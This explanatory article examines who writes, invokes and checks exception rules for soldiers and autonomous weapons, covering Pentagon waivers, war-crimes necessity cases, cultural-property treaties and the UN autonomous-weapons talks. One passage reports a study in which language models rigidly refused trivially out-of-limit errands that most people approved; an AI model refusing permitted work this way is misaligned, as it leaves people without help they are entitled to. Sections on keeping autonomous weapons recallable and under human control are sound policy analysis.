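# Who should define exception rules and their precedence for human and robotic systems in war

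## What are exception rules in war, and what does it mean for one to take precedence?

A military crew on operations is subject to several sets of rules at once. The law of war consists of the treaties and customary rules that bind every party to an armed conflict. Rules of engagement are a state's own directives on when, where and how its forces may use force. There are also many orders and safety instructions for particular weapons. Nearly all of these rules have conditions under which somebody may set them aside. For example, a sentry with orders to ask permission before firing does not usually have to ask while under fire.

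An exception rule states when people or systems may or must set another rule aside, who may do so, and within what limits. Precedence determines which rule to follow when two rules apply and conflict. Rules of engagement are often stricter than the law of war, but they cannot legalize a forbidden act such as firing on an ambulance doing medical work. Within the law, states and commanders have considerable freedom to write exceptions.

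### The parts of an exception

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), Directive 3000.09, contains an example of an exception rule. Three senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve them again before fielding. Any of the four officials on these two panels may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense for a waiver in cases of "urgent military need".

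An exception rule has five parts. The first is the rule it displaces, here the senior review. The second is a trigger, here urgent military need, which the directive does not define. The third is someone or something with the power to invoke the exception, here the Deputy Secretary. The fourth is a set of limits on scope and time. The waiver lifts the senior review but not the directive's separate requirement for a legal review, which checks that forces can use the weapon lawfully, and it has no expiry date. The fifth is a duty to report. The waiver paragraph contains no such duty, but the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) reports that the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver under the directive.

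Such gaps matter because a waiver without an end date can outlast the emergency that justified it. The White House took more care over time limits in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), its June 2026 order on military and intelligence uses of AI. The memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policy. According to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026), waivers under the memorandum last at most a year, and agencies must report them to two presidential advisers.

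Some exceptions permit force that another rule bars, as with the sentry. Others forbid force that an order would otherwise require, so a crew ordered to stop all traffic on a road must still spare the ambulance. Wrongly applying the first kind can kill someone the rules were meant to protect, while wrongly applying the second can leave a threat in place.

Another group of exceptions moves a decision between a person and a machine. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must either break off or get further input from its operator. Control can also pass from the person to the machine. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, a drone that loiters and then dives onto its target, flew mostly under a human pilot but could keep pursuing a chosen target after the data link failed, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s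 Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Handover rules determine who decides to use force, but they are easy to miss because they look like engineering settings, such as a timeout or a lost-link behaviour.

### Writing, invoking and checking

People arguing about who should have the final say over exceptions tend to confuse three powers: writing an exception, invoking it in a particular case, and checking whether it is used properly, preferably at the time rather than afterwards. It is seldom wise for one person to hold all three.

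Under the Pentagon's waiver, one office holds two of the powers. Kathleen Hicks approved the 2023 directive as Deputy Secretary of Defense, and the Deputy Secretary may also waive the review it requires. Congress has a small share of the checking power. It is notified of a waiver after the department issues it and of a change to the directive within 30 days, but neither notice gives it a veto. When NSPM-11 ordered the department to update the directive, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary in a letter what would offset the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or curtailed human judgment over force. A week later, he was still waiting for a reply, according to *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, from the news site NOTUS.

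### When two rules conflict

The International Law Commission's *Fragmentation of International Law* (2006) sets out the methods lawyers usually use when rules conflict. The Commission is the United Nations body that develops and codifies international law. Under the report's definition, two rules conflict only if both cover the facts, both bind the party concerned, and they lead to incompatible decisions. Before declaring a conflict, a lawyer should try to read the rules so that a person can obey both, which resolves many apparent conflicts.

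Three familiar principles apply to the conflicts that remain. First, the rule with higher authority takes precedence. In international law, a few peremptory rules, such as the ban on genocide, override any agreement that conflicts with them, and in an army, a superior headquarters outranks a battery commander. Second, a specific rule takes precedence over a more general one, because its drafters had the circumstances more closely in mind. Third, a later rule takes precedence, on the assumption that whoever issued it meant to replace the earlier one.

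An exception usually takes precedence because it is more specific than the rule it displaces. The International Law Commission illustrates this principle with the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. The Court held that the human-rights ban on arbitrary killing continues in wartime, but that the law of war, as the more specific body of law, determines which killings are arbitrary. The general rule still applies to whatever the special rule does not cover. A special rule may also have to give way if applying it would frustrate the purpose of the general rule or harm third parties.

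The later-rule principle is weaker. It works best between rules in the same regime that bind the same parties, and it carries little weight between treaties from different fields. When the more specific rule is also the older one, the two principles conflict, and the Commission declined to rank them, leaving the choice to context. That approach is tolerable for judges with months to deliberate, but less so for a gun crew that may have only seconds.

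### An air defence battery with three rules

Take an invented air defence battery, a unit of radars and missile launchers guarding an airfield. Its crew has three rules:

- The approval rule: do not fire without approval from headquarters.
- The missile rule: fire at once on a missile heading for the battery.
- The friendly rule: never fire on a track that identifies itself as friendly. (A track is the radar's running record of one object in the sky.)

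Suppose a fast object dives towards the battery. The radar software classifies it as a missile, but the object is also transmitting the coded reply that friendly aircraft use, and headquarters has not answered the crew's call. Headquarters issued the approval rule and the friendly rule before the deployment, and the battery's commander added the missile rule the day before, after a near miss.

| Principle | Missile rule against approval rule | Missile rule against friendly rule |
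|---|---|---|
| Higher authority wins | Hold fire | Hold fire |
| More specific rule wins | Fire | No answer |
| Later rule wins | Fire | Fire |

The missile rule is more specific than the approval rule because it picks out one kind of target from all possible targets. Specificity doesn't settle whether the missile rule takes precedence over the friendly rule, because "missiles heading for the battery" and "tracks that identify themselves as friendly" overlap, but neither group contains the other. Which rule is newer is also an accident. If headquarters had reissued the friendly rule this morning, the last entry in the table would be reversed. A conscientious crew could fire or hold fire and cite a respectable principle for either choice.

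Ranking the rules explicitly beforehand resolves the conflict, but either order carries a risk. If the friendly rule comes first, an enemy who copies the friendly signal can attack the battery without being fired on. If the missile rule comes first, the battery may kill a friendly pilot whose aircraft the software has misclassified as a missile. The wording of the trigger matters just as much. "A missile heading for the battery" describes a fact about the world, but the crew or the computer only ever has a track that software has classed as a missile.

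### In, on and out of the loop

How much of this the crew decides depends on how the battery operates. An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further operator intervention. People often describe the alternatives by the human's place in a decision "loop", and the Congressional Research Service matches those phrases to the Pentagon's categories. With a human in the loop, the weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, which the Pentagon calls semi-autonomous. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets itself while an operator watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets without supervision.

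A supervised weapon still counts as autonomous under Directive 3000.09 because the definition depends on what the weapon can do without an operator's input. With a human in the loop, the battery does not fire until somebody acts, whereas with a human on the loop it fires unless the operator stops it, so an operator who hesitates has in effect allowed the shot.

The labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe how a weapon is used as much as the weapon itself. Just Security gives the example of the Altius drones made by the US company Anduril. The drones can carry out a whole mission alone, and Anduril has marketed them as having an operator on the loop. But its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call on each engagement, which puts the human in the loop. A policy change could reverse that without any change to the hardware. States also do not share a definition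 of lethal autonomous weapons.

Even within one government, people use these terms inconsistently. A defence official told NOTUS in June 2026 that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". But the think tank CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written about the directive's 2012 version, pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" appeared nowhere in the Defense Department's policy. The 2023 text requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Congressional Research Service states explicitly that this judgment does not have to mean manual control of the weapon. It can be a decision, made well beforehand, about where and how to use the weapon.

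### Why automation changes the problem

Schieman (2024) argues in *LAWS and the Law* that a soldier's ability to interpret an exception on the spot is far more impressive than it looks. Schieman places rules on a scale from concrete to abstract. Computer commands are at the concrete end, because anyone who understands them knows how to apply them. Moral rules such as "treat people with respect" are at the abstract end. The laws of war lie in between, and people move along the scale without noticing.

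Schieman gives the everyday example of telling a young son not to hit people. The instruction really means something like "never hit anyone unless they are physically harming you", and even that leaves out pre-emption and proportion. Rewriting it as "unless strictly necessary" brings back the vagueness that the rewriting was supposed to remove. Rules can also conflict with each other. The law of war protects medical personnel, while a local rule may let soldiers fire on unmarked vehicles, so the two conflict when an unmarked vehicle is collecting the wounded. Fighters have also used such vehicles to recover weapons, and Schieman concludes that the two rules cannot settle the case without knowledge of the context.

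The roboticist Ronald Arkin took the opposing view in 2009, arguing that machines might follow the laws of war more consistently than soldiers because they feel no fear or anger. He cited a US Army survey in which soldiers back from Iraq expressed tolerance of abuse and torture. Schieman accepts that soldiers break the law but replies that, with rare exceptions, they understand what it requires when they do. Schieman considers it an empirical question whether machines can reach that understanding. Arkin's argument is strongest for clear rules applied under stress, such as the friendly rule when the battery's crew is frightened at night. It is much weaker when the difficulty is working out which rule governs.

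*Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2025) reports an experiment in which 303 people and a range of language models from 2024 and 2025 applied the same everyday policies. In one scenario, a friend asks for flour with a price limit of $10, but the flour costs $10.01. Of the human participants, 92.3% bought it, while the models almost always refused. People also adjusted to the size of the breach. Most approved a delivery 0.01 miles outside the permitted radius, and 90.6% refused one 15 miles outside. People refused significantly less often than OpenAI's models in all 60 combinations of scenario and severity, and less often than Google's Gemini models, the most flexible group, in 48.

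The study tested civilian errands on models that newer ones have since replaced, so its refusal rates are no guide to how a weapon would behave in 2026. Rigidity is also not always a fault, since whoever wrote the friendly rule may want it followed rigidly. The study's findings on how to reduce rigidity are more durable. Asking the models to reason within an ethical framework did not help, but training them on people's explanations of their choices did. With as few as 50 such examples, DiSorbo and colleagues got OpenAI models to follow the more human pattern in scenarios outside their training.

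Somebody must therefore set a machine's exceptions before the operation, either in code or by choosing training examples. If they are trained in, there may be no written rule that an officer or a lawyer could read and correct. Whoever sets the exceptions must also anticipate events that a soldier would radio in about. In a hypothetical example from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the swarm may now hunt them one by one, and drones out of radio contact have only the limits that somebody set in advance.

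That somebody is often a contractor's engineer, who is outside the chain of command, the line of people through whom military authority and orders pass. NSPM-11 reflects some concern about this. According to Small Wars Journal's summary, the updated directive must ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command, and contracts must stop vendors from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval. The official who spoke to NOTUS placed responsibility for lawful use on the human operator and the chain of command, not on the software. On that view, an operator can be held responsible for an exception that an engineer wrote and a machine invoked.

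## Which exceptions does the law of war allow, and can states agree on new ones for machines?

An engineer who sets a timeout and a general who signs rules of engagement must both follow the law of war, and neither can expand what it allows. States have written fewer exceptions into that law than the phrase "military necessity" suggests, and those exceptions limit everyone else's. Military necessity permits measures needed to defeat an enemy if the law of war does not forbid them. Lawyers and generals once disagreed sharply about the condition that the law must not forbid the measure.

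### Why necessity does not excuse a breach

In the late nineteenth century, several German jurists defended a doctrine called *Kriegsraison*, named after a maxim that the necessities of war take precedence over its customs. They held that commanders ordinarily had to obey the laws of war but could break them when obedience would defeat the aim of the war or leave an army in extreme danger. In effect, every rule had the same exception, and the side that stood to gain from it decided when it applied.

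The serious argument for a general exception for necessity was that no state will accept destruction in order to keep a rule, so a law that requires this will fail when it matters most. The usual reply is that the drafters had already allowed for military needs when they wrote the rules. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid armies to destroy enemy property unless the necessities of war imperatively demand it. Their ban on killing an enemy who has surrendered has no such condition. A general exception would erase the difference between those two rules.

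After 1945, courts repeatedly heard the argument that military necessity excused breaking the laws of war. In Hamburg, a British military court tried Heinz-Wilhelm Eck, a U-boat captain whose crew had sunk the steamer *Peleus* and then fired on the rafts and wreckage that survivors were clinging to. Eck argued that he had to remove traces of the sinking to save his submarine from Allied aircraft. The court convicted him, and a firing squad executed him. At Nuremberg, American judges told the directors of the Krupp arms company that if a belligerent could disregard the rules whenever it thought its situation critical, the laws of war would cease to exist. In the Hostages case, against German generals who had served in south-eastern Europe and Norway, another American tribunal held that armies must follow the rules "even if it results in the loss of a battle or even a war".

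Yet the tribunal in the Hostages case acquitted one of those generals, Lothar Rendulic, on a charge where he had pleaded necessity. Retreating through northern Norway in late 1944, Rendulic's troops had burned the houses of Finnmark to deny shelter to a Soviet force he expected to pursue him. No large pursuit came, but the judges asked only whether Rendulic had made an honest judgment on what he knew at the time, and they decided that he had. His plea could succeed because the rule on enemy property contains an exception for necessity, whereas Eck's failed because the rule protecting shipwrecked sailors has no such exception.

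The accepted position is still that necessity permits a departure from a rule only where the rule itself provides for one. The US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* takes the same position. The Rendulic test also presupposes a person whose honest belief a court can examine, so it is hard to use if a machine has decided that the exception applies.

In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice could not decide whether using them would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. The judges split seven to seven on that paragraph, and the president's casting vote carried it. Critics have seen this as an indirect return of *Kriegsraison*, since the Court left open whether survival might outweigh rules that otherwise bind everyone. However, the passage concerns the survival of a whole state, so a commander who merely risks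 losing an airfield cannot rely on it.

### Treaty exceptions that name who decides

In December 1943, General Dwight Eisenhower warned Allied commanders in Italy that people sometimes spoke of military necessity when it would be "more truthful to speak of military convenience". Seven weeks later, Allied bombers destroyed the abbey of Monte Cassino in the belief that German troops were using it, though most historians now think they were not.

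A treaty can guard against this by fixing the rank of the person who may invoke the exception. The 1954 Hague Convention on cultural property does so for sites under "special protection", its highest level of protection. Unless the enemy is already misusing such a site, only an officer commanding a force of at least division size, usually more than ten thousand soldiers, can establish that necessity requires withdrawing its immunity. Article 11 contains all five parts of an exception rule, including a duty to report in writing. The article has rarely mattered in practice because few states registered sites for special protection.

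The 1954 text was much looser for ordinary cultural property. States could set the protection aside where military necessity imperatively required it, and the treaty did not specify who should decide. Forty-five years later, Article 6 of the Second Protocol assigned the decision to a lower-ranking officer, the commander of a battalion-sized force, typically several hundred soldiers. It also made an exception for commanders of smaller forces "where circumstances do not permit otherwise". For a new top tier of sites under "enhanced protection", the drafters reserved the decision for the highest operational level of command, except in immediate self-defence.

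Article 54 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions, forbids attacking or destroying crops, livestock, drinking-water works and similar objects in order to deny their value as sustenance to civilians or the enemy. Paragraph 5 lets a state defending its own territory against invasion depart from that rule, but it doesn't specify what rank of officer may make that decision.

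| Provision | Who decides | Trigger | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 Hague Convention, Article 11 | Commander of a division-sized force or larger | Unavoidable military necessity, in exceptional cases | Only while the necessity lasts; notice to the enemy if circumstances permit; written reasons to an international official |
| 1999 Second Protocol, Article 6 (attacks) | Commander of a battalion-sized force or larger, or of a smaller one if circumstances leave no choice | Imperative military necessity, where the site's function has made it a military objective and no feasible alternative exists | Only while those conditions last; advance warning if circumstances permit |
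| 1999 Second Protocol, Article 13 | Highest operational level of command, except in immediate self-defence | The site's use has made it a military objective, and only an attack can end that use | Precautions to limit damage; warning and time to comply, with the same self-defence exception |
| Additional Protocol I, Article 54(5) | The defending state | Imperative military necessity in defence against invasion | Only on national territory under that state's own control |

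In the earlier air defence example, suppose an enemy team is steering drones towards the airfield from the tower of an old monastery that has only ordinary protection. The battery has perhaps a hundred soldiers, fewer than a battalion, so Article 6 requires its captain to ask a more senior commander before striking the tower. If the radio is dead and the drones are already on their way, the captain may decide alone. But the captain also judges whether circumstances really leave no choice, which brings back, at a lower level, some of the self-judging that the rank requirement was meant to prevent.

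If read literally, both cultural-property treaties reserve this decision to an officer in command, so software could not make it. Software could still carry out the strike, but the time limit would be difficult because the exception lasts only while the enemy is using the tower. If the team leaves while the battery's weapon is in flight, the captain's decision no longer covers the attack.

Article 54(5) would be even harder to automate. Wars are often fought over which land is whose "national territory," so two armies that claim the same province could each believe the exception applies to them. A map loaded into a weapon would have to use one side's borders. The exception also applies only to the ban on destroying supplies, not to the separate prohibition, in the article's first paragraph, on starving civilians as a method of warfare.

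### Rules with no exception, and the duty to stop

Many of the most important rules have no exception for military necessity. Armies may never torture prisoners, order that there be no survivors, or direct attacks at civilians who are taking no direct part in the fighting. States have also removed exceptions that used to exist. The judges in the Hostages case believed that customary law still let an occupying army execute hostages as a last resort, under strict conditions. A year later, the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 prohibited taking civilians hostage at all.

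Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. An attacker must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the attack would cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage. This duty is not limited to any rank. According to the Red Cross's 1987 commentary, it applies above all to the people carrying out an attack, such as a pilot who sees that the target is not what the briefing described.

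These provisions tend to require a senior officer's permission to harm something the law normally protects, but they place the duty to stop on anyone in a position to stop. A military would reverse this arrangement if it gave its automated systems broad discretion to start engagements and let only a general call them off.

The duty to cancel an attack when a reason to do so "becomes apparent" is hard to apply to machines. A pilot may notice a school bus beside the target, but a loitering weapon out of radio contact registers only what its sensors and software can distinguish. If nobody can see through its camera and the software has no category for buses, the bus does not become apparent to anyone. A commander could then comply with the duty to cancel by using a weapon that never reveals a reason to cancel. The duty to verify targets partly closes this gap because it applies before launch.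 *Target Selection by Machines*, from the Lieber Institute, West Point's law-of-war centre, argues that verification concerns the particular object under attack. Knowing that mobile rocket launchers are military targets does not establish that what a sensor has detected is a launcher "rather than an ice-cream van".

On that reading, existing law already restricts machines considerably. It does not settle what level of confidence the software must reach, how recently a person must have checked, or who may accept a lower standard when the enemy is close. New exceptions for machines would address these questions, which governments have been discussing in Geneva for more than a decade.

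### What the UN expert group wrote

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. It has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. In 2023, its members told a Group of Governmental Experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons, without settling what kind of instrument. The Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, led the group through successive drafts known as the rolling text.

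The version dated 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to keep the use and effects of these weapons lawful. It then lists measures that states "should" take:

- Judgment: the weapons operate under a responsible chain of command, and a human assesses the legal obligations.
- Control: those responsible can anticipate the effects, with limits on the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements.
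- Intervention: the system cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without a human, including through learning during the mission.
- Deactivation: people can switch the weapon off "in a timely manner and/or" it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.

A further measure keeps the weapons to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

Because the deactivation measure says "and/or", a weapon that nobody can recall would satisfy it by shutting itself down after an hour. During that hour, nobody could carry out the Article 57 duty to call off an attack. The battery's captain could not stop the weapon even after learning that the enemy had left the monastery.

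The draft does not specify who may depart from these measures. Its one express exception lets states keep weapons that cannot comply with the law of war, in the minimum quantity needed for training and for developing countermeasures, but requires states to destroy them afterwards. The treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions contain similar provisions. Elsewhere, the draft's wording leaves room for judgment. Someone must decide what is appropriate to the context, which modifications are significant and how quickly a timely deactivation must happen. The draft identifies that person only as "a human" or "those responsible", whereas the diplomats of 1954 specified who had to decide. Either a corporal or a divisional commander could therefore double a drone's search area and satisfy the draft's requirement for human intervention.

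In January, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) identified a related weakness in the draft, which required human control but did not clearly prohibit weapons that lack it. The organisation also wanted to restore a deleted requirement that a weapon's effects be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible for using it.

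That requirement returned in the draft report of July 2026 but was removed again in the final negotiations. The group officially adopted its report on 4 September, although the chair had proposed stopping the clock that afternoon and the meeting ended in the early hours of the next day. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the United States and Russia, among others, insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version dropped references to design and development and to ethical considerations, and narrowed the applicable law from all international law to the law of war. It kept the principle that compliance requires human control and judgment.

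The order of the words was also in dispute. In a statement to the group days before the adoption, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Bonnie Docherty asked delegates to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control". The new wording was "control and human judgment". According to a United Nations transcript, Greece's delegate said Greece preferred the original wording but accepted the change because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

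The report does define lethal autonomous weapon systems. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the new characterisation: weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operating the system. Earlier drafts required the parts to be functionally integrated. The looser wording could cover a network in which one sensor finds the target, another confirms it and a third unit fires, with the roles changing from minute to minute. EJIL: Talk! points out that people may then be unable to say in advance which combination counts as the weapon. This is a serious difficulty for exception rules, because a limit on "the system" has little force if the system exists only for one engagement, and a commander who may suspend that limit needs to know which parts it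 applies to.

Before the adoption, the chair read into the record an interpretation that bears on a case from the previous section, the drone swarm sent against a tank formation that has scattered. According to the United Nations transcript, which speech-recognition software produced, the characterisation distinguishes a "specific group of targets", such as a formation that the attackers themselves have picked out, from a class of targets within which the system chooses. A weapon that chooses within a class meets the definition. A swarm sent against one identified formation apparently would not, but a swarm allowed to hunt any tank in the area would. Once the tanks scatter, a swarm that was outside the definition at launch could come under it in flight.

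Turkey's delegate then said that Turkey had joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new legal obligations and that "control and human judgment" sets no standard beyond existing law. It joined on the further understanding that the paragraph on control allows autonomous functions, including self-protection, within parameters a human has authorised beforehand. This amounts to a self-defence exception for machines, which Turkey wrote on its own behalf. If other states do the same, they will disagree about what the shared text permits.

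### The November 2026 review conference

The report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November. Support for moving on to negotiations had been growing. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) describes a joint statement by 42 states in September 2025 and counts more than 70 supporters a year later. Human Rights Watch counted 76 that September, including 70 parties to the convention, a majority of its parties. During the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots put the figure at 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST, a legal news service, describes those 98 more cautiously, as states "supporting or open to" negotiating a binding instrument.

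A majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, openly favours a treaty and describes how the wording changed through the last night. The protocol was first replaced by an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and a presumption in favour of a protocol, and the presumption was then dropped. At around two in the morning, the draft was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

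The expert group has a mandate to draft an instrument by consensus in 2027 and 2028. Governments will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes and helps develop the law of war, regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate for a binding treaty.

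The two main opponents gave different reasons. The United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions, JURIST reports. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) says the United States also resisted fixed thresholds that could constrain operations. In earlier rounds it had argued that existing law does not require human control, which the United Kingdom and Brazil disputed, according to Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. If the law does require human control, a commander can drop it only under an exception that somebody has the power to grant; otherwise, the commander can drop it when another way of complying with the law works better.

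Russia raised procedural objections in November and maintained that the law of war already governs autonomous weapons. At a preparatory meeting in September, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate had said he saw no convincing case for preventive restrictions and suggested that these weapons could reduce the harm of war. He accepted that human control is important for compliance but wanted to leave its "specific forms and methods" to each state, which would let Russia decide its own exceptions.

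### Does existing law suffice?

Washington and Moscow have good grounds for one of their claims, that the law of war binds people whatever technology they use. The rolling text confirms this in language close to that of the 1996 nuclear weapons opinion. Distinction, proportionality and the duty to cancel an attack apply to an officer who launches an autonomous weapon. A treaty that repeated these rules would add little, and one that fixed technical limits too early could rule out a future system that spares more civilians than a frightened gunner would. States are also obliged to review the legality of new weapons, so a procedure for catching the worst ones already exists.

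The ICRC accepts that existing law applies but wants to add to it. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written in August for the final session, supported the July draft as a basis for negotiation and proposed two additions. One would prohibit, "in all circumstances", autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents people. The other would limit all other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles, radars and warships.

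The argument for the first proposal is that a fighter's status can change. A soldier who is wounded or surrendering becomes protected at once, and the ICRC finds it hard to picture realistic combat in which a machine targeting people would not run a significant risk of killing such a soldier. It also fears that these weapons would spread to police forces and armed groups. The second proposal deals with objects whose status depends on their use. A civilian bus that carried troops in the morning may be carrying civilians again by the time a weapon reaches it, whereas a tank stays military all day. The ICRC rightly claims only that the remaining risk is significantly lower, because the restriction guards against changes in a target's status but not against a sensor mistaking an ice-cream van for a launcher.

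Both proposals avoid the need for an exception by removing the judgment that would require one. But they would also rule out weapons a military could plausibly want, such as an automatic gun covering a fenced and evacuated strip of front line. An army that thinks it can reliably keep civilians out of such a strip will regard an absolute ban as too broad. The ICRC would reply that soldiers who enter the strip to surrender are also protected.

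Neither side's position closes the practical gap. Existing law requires the battery's crew to stop an attack when the target proves to be civilian. It does not specify whether the crew may send a weapon beyond recall, for how long, or on whose authority. For now, each state decides those questions alone. Austria warned at the September meeting that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law. The warning applies especially to coalitions, where two armies may share one network and need the same answer.

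### Are states too slow or too general?

The record supports the criticism that the CCW talks have been slow. Human Rights Watch counts twelve years of discussion there. According to a report by the United Nations (2022), the expert group's task in 2021 was to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". That task has since progressed to elaborating elements of an instrument and, five years later, an instrument. The delay is partly due to limited meeting time, since the group met formally for only ten days a year between 2024 and 2026.

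States have moved faster, even in this forum. They adopted the CCW protocol on blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used such weapons widely. The landmine treaty of 1997 took about fourteen months from Canada's invitation to the signing, because the governments that wanted it negotiated outside the CCW and did not require consensus. Løvold now expects supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty to take a similar route. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and an autonomous weapons treaty without them would leave out much of the technology it was meant to govern.

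The charge that states can write only generalities is much weaker, because the CCW's own rules on landmines, revised by consensus in 1996, are exact about a weapon that kills without anyone firing it. Anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves within 30 days, with no more than 10% failing, and a back-up mechanism must leave at most one in a thousand working after 120 days. Other anti-personnel mines must normally lie in a marked and fenced area that military personnel monitor. The rules also include exceptions. An army that enemy action has forced out of the area need not maintain the fence and monitoring, but must resume both when it returns. Units may set certain directional mines without a fence for up to 72 hours if they stay close by and keep civilians out. The United States, Russia and China are bound by these rules.

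An equivalent for autonomous weapons might cap how long a weapon may operate when it cannot be recalled, let a commander of a specified rank extend that period during an attack, and require a written report afterwards. Diplomats lack the shared experience they had with mines, whose effects on civilians were well known and whose failure rates engineers could test. Software changes with each update, and governments are reluctant to show rivals how theirs performs. A treaty would need that information only to set performance thresholds, and could set the rank, the time limit and the duty to report without it.

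States could also agree on a common form for exceptions without a treaty, and allies that share air defences have a practical reason to do so. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* criticises the assumption that states must choose between a treaty and nothing, and notes that in 2019 they agreed guiding principles under which humans retain responsibility for decisions about these weapons. But states can ignore a voluntary form when it is inconvenient, which is also when commanders are tempted to plead necessity.

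Treaties have the same weakness. Around the start of 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the landmine treaty, citing the threat from Russia. Apart from small stocks for training and clearance, the treaty bans its members from having mines in any circumstances, so a government that expected an invasion could only comply or leave. Article 54(5) was drafted in the 1970s amid the same fear of invasion. It gives an invaded state an exception on its own territory and keeps the rule in force everywhere else.

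## How do armed forces write exceptions and decide which rule wins?

A treaty exception such as Article 54(5) leaves each state to decide which of its officers may use it. Armed forces settle that question, and many smaller ones, through layers of rules that different people sign. In the United States, the layers are as follows.

| Layer | Who issues it | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| Law of war | States together | Set limits that no lower layer can loosen |
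| National law | Legislature and courts | Forbid acts that the law of war allows |
| Political direction | President and Defense Secretary | Narrow the lawful options for reasons of policy |
| Standing rules of engagement | Defense Secretary approves, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issues | Set the baseline for operations abroad |
| Supplemental measures | Defense Secretary or a commander, depending on the measure | Restrict force for one operation, or grant a power that a senior level has withheld |
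| Commander's orders | Any commander | Tighten the rules received from above |
| Unit procedures | Unit commander | Settle how troops carry out what the rules allow |

The US standing rules are a 2005 instruction that the Department of Defense (2023) released with many passages blacked out, and later amendments may be missing. Most countries keep their rules secret, so the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) provides a public model that any country can use. According to Just Security, US rules for a particular war are usually first worked out in detail at a combatant command, the four-star headquarters that runs operations in a region.

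Commanders may restrict the rules they receive but may not authorise their forces to exceed them. A commander who needs more freedom has to ask for it. In one sample message in the US instruction, a task force requests permission to use riot control agents, including pepper spray, because of crime in its area. US commanders who tighten a rule that the Defense Secretary approved must notify the Secretary as soon as practicable. A tighter rule can still get soldiers killed or make a mission fail.

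This changes the answer in the earlier air defence example. The commander's missile rule was later and more specific than headquarters' approval rule, but a battery commander has no power to loosen an order from above. The missile rule was valid only if it restated a right that headquarters had no authority to withhold, as self-defence is under the US rules.

Armies also need a default for actions their rules do not mention. The US standing rules let commanders use any lawful weapon or tactic unless a senior level has restricted it or required approval for it. In the model by Cole and colleagues, commanders must instead assume that anything the rules do not mention is forbidden, except self-defence. Two armies with identical lists of rules could therefore behave quite differently in a situation the lists do not cover.

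### Self-defence

Under the US standing rules, unit commanders always keep the "inherent right and obligation" to defend their units and other US forces nearby. Either a hostile act or hostile intent is enough to trigger it. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against US forces or against people or property the United States has designated. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force. Both definitions include force meant to impede the unit's mission. Anyone at any level may judge whether force is imminent, based on all the facts known at the time. Imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous".

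The limits on self-defence are also fairly loose. Troops should give a warning if there is time, and may use force only while the threat continues. The force should not exceed what is required in nature, duration or scope. A unit acting in self-defence does not need approval from above, but the law of war still applies to what it does.

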